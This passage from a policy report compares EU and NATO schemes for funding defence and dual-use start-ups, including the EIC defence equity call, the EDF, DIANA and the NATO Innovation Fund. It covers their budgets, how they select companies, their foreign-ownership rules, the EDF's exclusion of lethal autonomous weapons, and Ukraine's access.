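| Where companies can be based | EU and countries associated with Horizon Europe, unless the work programme sets limits | As for the Accelerator | EU, Ukraine, and EEA countries associated with Horizon Europe |

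The defence call excludes companies controlled by other countries, unless the government of the country where the company is based approves guarantees that protect European security interests. According to the European Innovation Council (2026), the call will be the first time an EU funding programme invests directly in the shares of defence companies. The programme will invest alongside other investors, typically in funding rounds of €50 million to €150 million.

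The call can support between three and ten companies with €10 million to €30 million each. Its budget is only about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's. Applications closed on 28 October 2026. The EIC expects to announce the results in early 2027 and to continue its defence support that year.

### Combining money from two programmes

The same regulation added Article 8a to the EDF's rules. It lets one project receive grants from the EDF and another EU programme, as long as the grants cover different costs. For example, if a consortium were developing a sensor to detect damage to undersea cables, a civilian programme could pay €3 million for tests with a telecoms company, and the EDF could pay €4 million to connect the sensor to naval vessels. The consortium could not charge the same engineer's hours to both grants, and the two grants together could not exceed the project's eligible costs.

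Each programme's own rules still apply to its share. If the €3 million came from one of Horizon Europe's collaborative research calls, that part would need a civil focus. Article 8a makes joint projects easier to finance, but the consortium still has to divide the work between civil and defence. Such a project may be simpler to arrange with the Digital Europe Programme, which funds computing, AI and cybersecurity. The regulation opened all of that programme's main objectives to dual-use projects.

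### "Dual use by default"

In July 2025, Zaharieva announced that the Commission's plan for Horizon Europe after 2027 would make the whole programme "open to dual use by default". The white paper's second option would have opened only selected parts. The change would end a 40-year-old restriction on the EU's research programmes. The EIC would support both defence and dual-use start-ups, with programme managers who could back risky projects, as at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Collaborative research would follow the same four policy areas as the planned European Competitiveness Fund, one of which covers defence, security and space. Zaharieva promised that the European Research Council, which funds basic science, would remain independent and let researchers choose their own subjects.

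Greenacre reports that research ministers welcomed the plan. Christina Egelund, Denmark's minister for higher education and science, said they were pleased that Horizon would remain a separate programme with a larger budget. The Commission proposed €175 billion, almost double the current amount. The European Parliament is asking for €200 billion, according to the EPP Group's *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme*.

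The debate was still going on in October 2026, when VIA Empresa's *L'horitzó del doble ús* (2026) described it as a sign that security had moved to the centre of the EU's agenda. The 2025 regulation leaves the rules of the next programme open, so the EIC exception does not commit the negotiators either way.

They may also have to decide before there is much evidence from the EIC. The Commission must monitor how the EIC uses its exceptions. The most useful data would show whether the companies attract private investors and find customers in both the civil and defence markets. The number of applications would be less useful, since companies will apply for almost any new funding.

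The EU could compare similar research calls with and without dual-use projects. If the dual-use calls led to fewer publications, fewer partners from outside the EU or fewer applications from universities, that would be a good reason to keep most of Horizon civilian. Spin-in projects such as ePERFECT could also provide evidence. If they quickly turn civilian results into working defence technology, the EU can keep the two kinds of research apart without losing much. If good results often go unused for years until a suitable EDF call opens, the case for opening the whole programme becomes much stronger.

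## Whether defence innovation should be organised by the EU or with NATO: DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

Start-ups that develop military technology can also seek public support outside the EU, from NATO's accelerator, DIANA, and the NATO Innovation Fund (NIF). Whether Europeans should rely on such programmes or build their own depends largely on whether they care more about controlling the technology or reaching a larger market.

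*EUDIS, HEDI, DIANA* (Möhring, 2024) compares three schemes from 2022 and links each to a different idea of who should run European defence. EUDIS, the EDF's scheme for start-ups and smaller companies, is the supranational model, because the Commission manages it. The Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI) belongs to the EDA, so national governments are in charge. Governments also run DIANA, but they include the United States, which Möhring calls "Europe's protector and technological competitor".

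The main argument for organising defence innovation through the EU is that it would make Europe less dependent on the United States. If American companies own a technology, or if it contains American parts, the US government may have a say in who can buy it. Möhring warns that the best ideas from a transatlantic programme could end up in the United States, where companies can find more money to develop them. Unlike NATO, the EU can also set common rules for companies.

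Supporters of the transatlantic model point to the size of the American market. By Möhring's figures, the United States spends about €100 billion a year on defence research and development and European states about €12 billion. NATO armies also need equipment that works together, which is easier if they test it together from the start. Countries with smaller defence industries, such as Sweden and Poland, also want American partners so that their companies don't depend on a few large European ones.

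Few governments want defence innovation organised only by the EU or only with NATO. Möhring expects most countries and their start-ups to use both EU and NATO schemes, and considers France the most likely to limit its involvement in NATO's.

### How DIANA works

DIANA publishes a call each June describing several military problems. The latest, for companies starting in January 2027, has six, including human survivability and the autonomy of uncrewed systems (NATO DIANA, 2026). A company proposes a technology that already works at least in the laboratory. The company's main place of business must be in a NATO country, and nationals of NATO countries must control it and own more than half of it, according to NATO DIANA's *FAQ* for another 2026 call. Universities and non-profit groups cannot apply.

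In *DIANA's Challenges for 2027 have launched!*, NATO DIANA sets out three rounds of selection. Evaluators first score a short proposal on its technical merits. They then score a longer one, which also covers military relevance and commercial prospects. Finally, the remaining applicants present their ideas to an online panel.

Each winner receives €100,000 and spends about six months in an accelerator programme, which provides mentors and introductions to investors and military users. The network has 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres, according to NATO DIANA (2025). After the programme, DIANA picks a few companies for its Mission Track, which offers up to €300,000 more for demonstrations and for finding a military customer. DIANA takes no shares in the companies and does not claim their intellectual property.

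DIANA is highly selective. For 2026 it chose 150 companies from over 3,600 proposals, or about 4%, and 15 of them reached the Mission Track (NATO DIANA, 2026). A year earlier it had chosen 72 from over 2,600, just under 3%, and 14 had advanced (NATO DIANA, 2025). DIANA has doubled the number of small grants but kept the number of larger ones almost the same. EUDIS is about as selective, with 499 applicants for 20 places in the third cohort of its business accelerator.

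DIANA also runs "dynamic challenges" for urgent needs. These skip the accelerator because they are for products that are nearly ready. The first, on software to help commanders make decisions, required a prototype that had already worked in realistic conditions.

The last step is the Rapid Adoption Service, which is meant to help defence start-ups because they often win grants but no customers. A government tells DIANA what it needs. DIANA then finds a suitable company from its programme and signs a research or prototype contract on the government's behalf. If the prototype works, the government can buy the product without another competition, and other allies can join. In 2025, NATO leaders set a target of adopting new technologies within 24 months.

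Two early contracts illustrate the process. The British defence ministry used the service to test an offline voice translator for medical teams, made by the Californian company MyLanguage (NATO DIANA, 2025). Canada's defence research agency then hired HonuWorx, a Scottish company, to study how its uncrewed underwater system could work at greater depths. According to NATO DIANA (2026), this was the first research contract DIANA had awarded for an ally. Both contracts linked a buyer and a company on opposite sides of the Atlantic, as the programme's founders intended, but neither involved a company or an army from the EU. Both were also for trials or studies, so they don't yet show that DIANA can take a product into regular service.

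DIANA's speed has come with weak financial controls. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) approved the accounts but criticised DIANA for paying companies in advance without requiring financial reports. The grant agreements had no audit clause. For testing grants, companies sent DIANA their own invoices instead of proof that they had paid the test centre. The auditors warned of a higher risk of misuse, though they did not report finding any. DIANA agreed to require more financial reporting, but argued that splitting the first €100,000 into instalments would be inappropriate because companies mainly use it to take part in the programme.

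### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NIF has 15 years to invest its €1 billion. According to NATO DIANA's *Are DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund related?*, it is a privately owned, for-profit entity, and NATO neither funds it nor takes part in its decisions. It buys stakes in companies and also invests in other venture capital funds, which choose their own companies. In June 2024 the NIF announced its first direct investments, in the German robot maker ARX Robotics and three British companies working on AI chips, lightweight materials and manufacturing in space.

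NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025) lists the 24 governments that back the fund. The eight allies that do not are Albania, Canada, Croatia, France, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Slovenia and the United States. France's absence is consistent with Möhring's account of French preferences, although France may have stayed out for other reasons, including cost.

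The absence of the United States and Canada matters more for the dispute. All the fund's government money comes from Europe and Türkiye, and NATO's *Innovation Support Mechanisms* describes its investments as open only to participants from the 24 countries. The NIF is therefore closer to a European fund with British, Norwegian, Icelandic and Turkish members than to a transatlantic one. Its managers must give priority to companies that have been through DIANA and have their headquarters in one of the 24 countries, which excludes French companies.

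### The EU's schemes compared

EUDIS pays for hackathons, coaching, a business accelerator and spin-in projects. The Commission planned about €2 billion for it by 2027, with €1.46 billion from the EDF and the rest from other public and private sources.

The EU's closest equivalents to the NIF are the Defence Equity Facility and the EIC's newer investments in defence companies. The Commission and the European Investment Fund, which finances smaller businesses, launched the facility with €175 million for 2024–2027. It invests through private funds and aims to attract enough outside money to reach €500 million.

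HEDI is much smaller. It awards prizes, tests new ideas and organises innovation challenges, using money from the EDA's general budget or from particular projects. Möhring puts its spending at €60,000 a year. HEDI also has the difficult job of improving cooperation between EUDIS and DIANA.

| Scheme | Money per year | Support | Size of award | Applicants | Countries and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
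| EDF | About €1 billion in 2026 | Grants | Under €20 million on average in 2025 | Mostly consortia | EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Ukraine; foreign-controlled companies need guarantees |
| EUDIS (part of the EDF) | About €250 million in 2026 | Grants, coaching, hackathons | From coaching to multi-million-euro grants | Mainly start-ups and smaller companies | EDF rules for EDF grants |
| Defence Equity Facility | About €44 million | Equity through private funds | Varies | Investment funds | EDF rules for EDF money |
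| HEDI | About €60,000, by Möhring's estimate | Prizes, trials of new ideas | Varies | Start-ups and larger companies | EU, with room for some outside partners |
| DIANA | €24.5 million spent in 2024 | Grants, mentoring, testing, contracts | €100,000, then up to €300,000 | Single companies or groups | All 32 NATO countries; majority ownership and control by their nationals |
| NIF | About €67 million | Equity | Varies | Companies and investment funds | The 24 participating countries |

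One of Möhring's comparisons gives DIANA €67 million a year, but that figure probably describes the NIF, since it is what €1 billion comes to when spread over 15 years. DIANA itself spent €9.4 million in 2023 and €24.5 million in 2024. In 2024 it awarded companies about €11.4 million, less than half of that year's spending. Grants for the 2026 cohort should come to about €19.5 million, not counting money for testing.

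Möhring also found that the EDF's first two rounds awarded only about half of the money set aside for disruptive technologies, though the fund has since exceeded the legal minimum for such spending. The EU still has far more money than NATO for defence innovation, but most of it goes to large consortia and conventional equipment.

### When a start-up takes American money

The EDF and DIANA differ most on foreign ownership. Suppose an Estonian start-up completes DIANA's programme with a sensor that detects submarines, and needs €10 million to expand. An American venture fund offers to invest. DIANA would accept this because the United States is in NATO. It even runs a network of screened investors from the alliance, as NATO DIANA's *Trusted capital for dual-use innovation across the Alliance* explains.

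The start-up then wants to join an EDF project. Article 9 of the EDF regulation excludes companies controlled by a country outside the EU and the fund's associated countries, or by an entity from such a country. Article 2 defines control as the ability to exercise "a decisive influence", directly or through other companies, but gives no percentage.

If the American fund buys 20% and gets ordinary voting rights, the start-up probably remains eligible, because the founders can outvote the fund. But venture investors often ask for further rights, and a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of chief executive may give the fund decisive influence. The start-up could then lose access to the EDF even though its founders still own 80% of it.

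If the fund buys 60%, it almost certainly has control. The start-up can then join only if the Estonian government approves guarantees and makes them available to the Commission. The guarantees must ensure that the investor cannot obstruct the project or see sensitive information, and that the company keeps the intellectual property. Nobody may export the results outside the EU and the associated countries, or access them from there, without Estonia's approval. The European Parliament and Council allowed no such exception for the location of management, so if the investor moves the company's top executives to Boston, guarantees cannot make the company eligible.

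The same test applies to investors from Britain, Canada and Türkiye. Without guarantees, a company they control can still cooperate with an EDF project, but the fund won't pay its costs.

Articles 20 and 23 also prohibit non-associated countries and their companies from controlling or restricting the project's results. If a small American shareholder also supplies an American component, and US export law restricts the finished sensor, the project may break this rule even though no American controls the start-up.

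If the start-up instead wants to sell its rights in the results to an American company, it must notify the Commission first. If the sale harms EU security interests or the fund's objectives, the start-up has to repay its EDF support. The same procedure covers exclusive licences for research results. Article 23 does not mention licences for development results, though an exclusive licence could still breach the general ban on foreign restrictions.

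Repayment is a weak deterrent when a technology is valuable. If the start-up received €2 million from the EDF and an American buyer offers €100 million, repaying the grant takes 2% of the price. National export and investment laws are likely to matter more then. The EDF's rules leave decisions on exports of finished products to governments, so a European company can sell the sensor to the US Navy if its government agrees.

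These rules protect European control but put the companies at some disadvantage. A start-up that gives up American capital to remain eligible may grow more slowly, and it may never receive a grant, since most EDF proposals fail.

### Autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the EDF regulation excludes lethal autonomous weapons from funding, but only those that strike people without meaningful human control. A system that shoots down drones without human approval can therefore qualify. Governments can still develop excluded weapons with their own money.

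DIANA's selection criteria for its 2027 challenges contain no comparable exclusion, though the detailed terms of a challenge or the laws of the country buying the product could still impose one. The principles for the responsible use of AI that NATO members agreed on in 2021 include the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but they do not ban any type of weapon. NATO takes no part in the NIF's decisions, so any limits on the fund's investments would have to come from its own policy, its investors or national law.

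DIANA is unlikely to fund a finished weapon because it focuses on technologies with civilian uses, but software that helps drones navigate or work together could later become part of one. The EDF's exclusion is clearer, but it would not necessarily prevent this either, because it applies to the project the fund supports, not to every later use of the results.

### Ukraine's place

The EU has given Ukrainian companies fuller access than NATO has. The EDF now treats Ukraine as an associated country, so Ukrainian companies can receive grants and count towards the minimum number of countries in a consortium, and Ukrainian ownership does not count as foreign control.

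Ukraine is not a NATO member, so its companies do not qualify for DIANA's ordinary challenges or the NIF. On 29 October 2026 DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum of understanding, DIANA's first with a partner country (NATO, 2026). DIANA will help Ukrainian developers understand NATO requirements, find places to test their products and overcome obstacles to growth, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026). The two sides also plan to align their catalogues of new technology and prepare joint competitions. In *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promises additional funding for joint projects but gives no amount.

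A separate NATO programme, UNITE – Brave NATO, is already funded and offers up to €50 million from NATO and Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology platform, to pairs of Ukrainian and allied companies. The first competition, on air defence and stopping drones, should award about €10 million. NATO also benefits because Ukrainian companies can test and improve equipment in a war, which accelerators in London or Halifax cannot reproduce.

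### Duplication or a division of labour

EUDIS and DIANA overlap most in their help for young companies. Both offer coaching, access to test sites and introductions to investors, and a start-up in an EU country that belongs to NATO can apply to both. Because only about 4% of applications succeed, good companies may spend a lot of time on similar applications that fail. But such high demand suggests that neither scheme is drawing applicants away from the other.

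The overlap costs little public money. DIANA's spending in 2024 was about 2% of what the EDF has available in an average year, so closing DIANA would free little money for the EDF. Closing EUDIS would save more, but NATO has no comparable budget to replace it.

For larger sums, the schemes could work in sequence. DIANA can pay one company €100,000 within months of its application, and the EDF can later support a consortium with millions. The EDF is much slower. According to the European Commission's *Commission to invest €1.07 billion in 57 defence projects* (2026), consortia that applied in 2025 learned the results only in April 2026. Some of this delay is reasonable for grants this large, especially given what the auditors found at DIANA.

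Möhring notes criticism of the EU's process, including questions about the neutrality of the Commission's experts and the influence of large arms companies, and an inquiry by the EU Ombudsman into how the Commission selects projects. Möhring also suggests that earlier EU funding strengthened companies that were already dominant. DIANA's grants to single companies are a useful counterweight but are too small to change the market.

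Coordination between the EU and NATO remains weak. Möhring judged in 2024 that the Commission and NATO had not been good at it, partly because Türkiye's disputes with Greece and Cyprus hamper their cooperation. HEDI, which is supposed to help, has almost no money. The schemes also give companies conflicting incentives, because DIANA introduces them to American investors whose terms may later shut them out of the EDF. Start-ups are usually least able to refuse their first large investment, but one that hopes to use both schemes has to check the EDF's ownership rules before accepting it.
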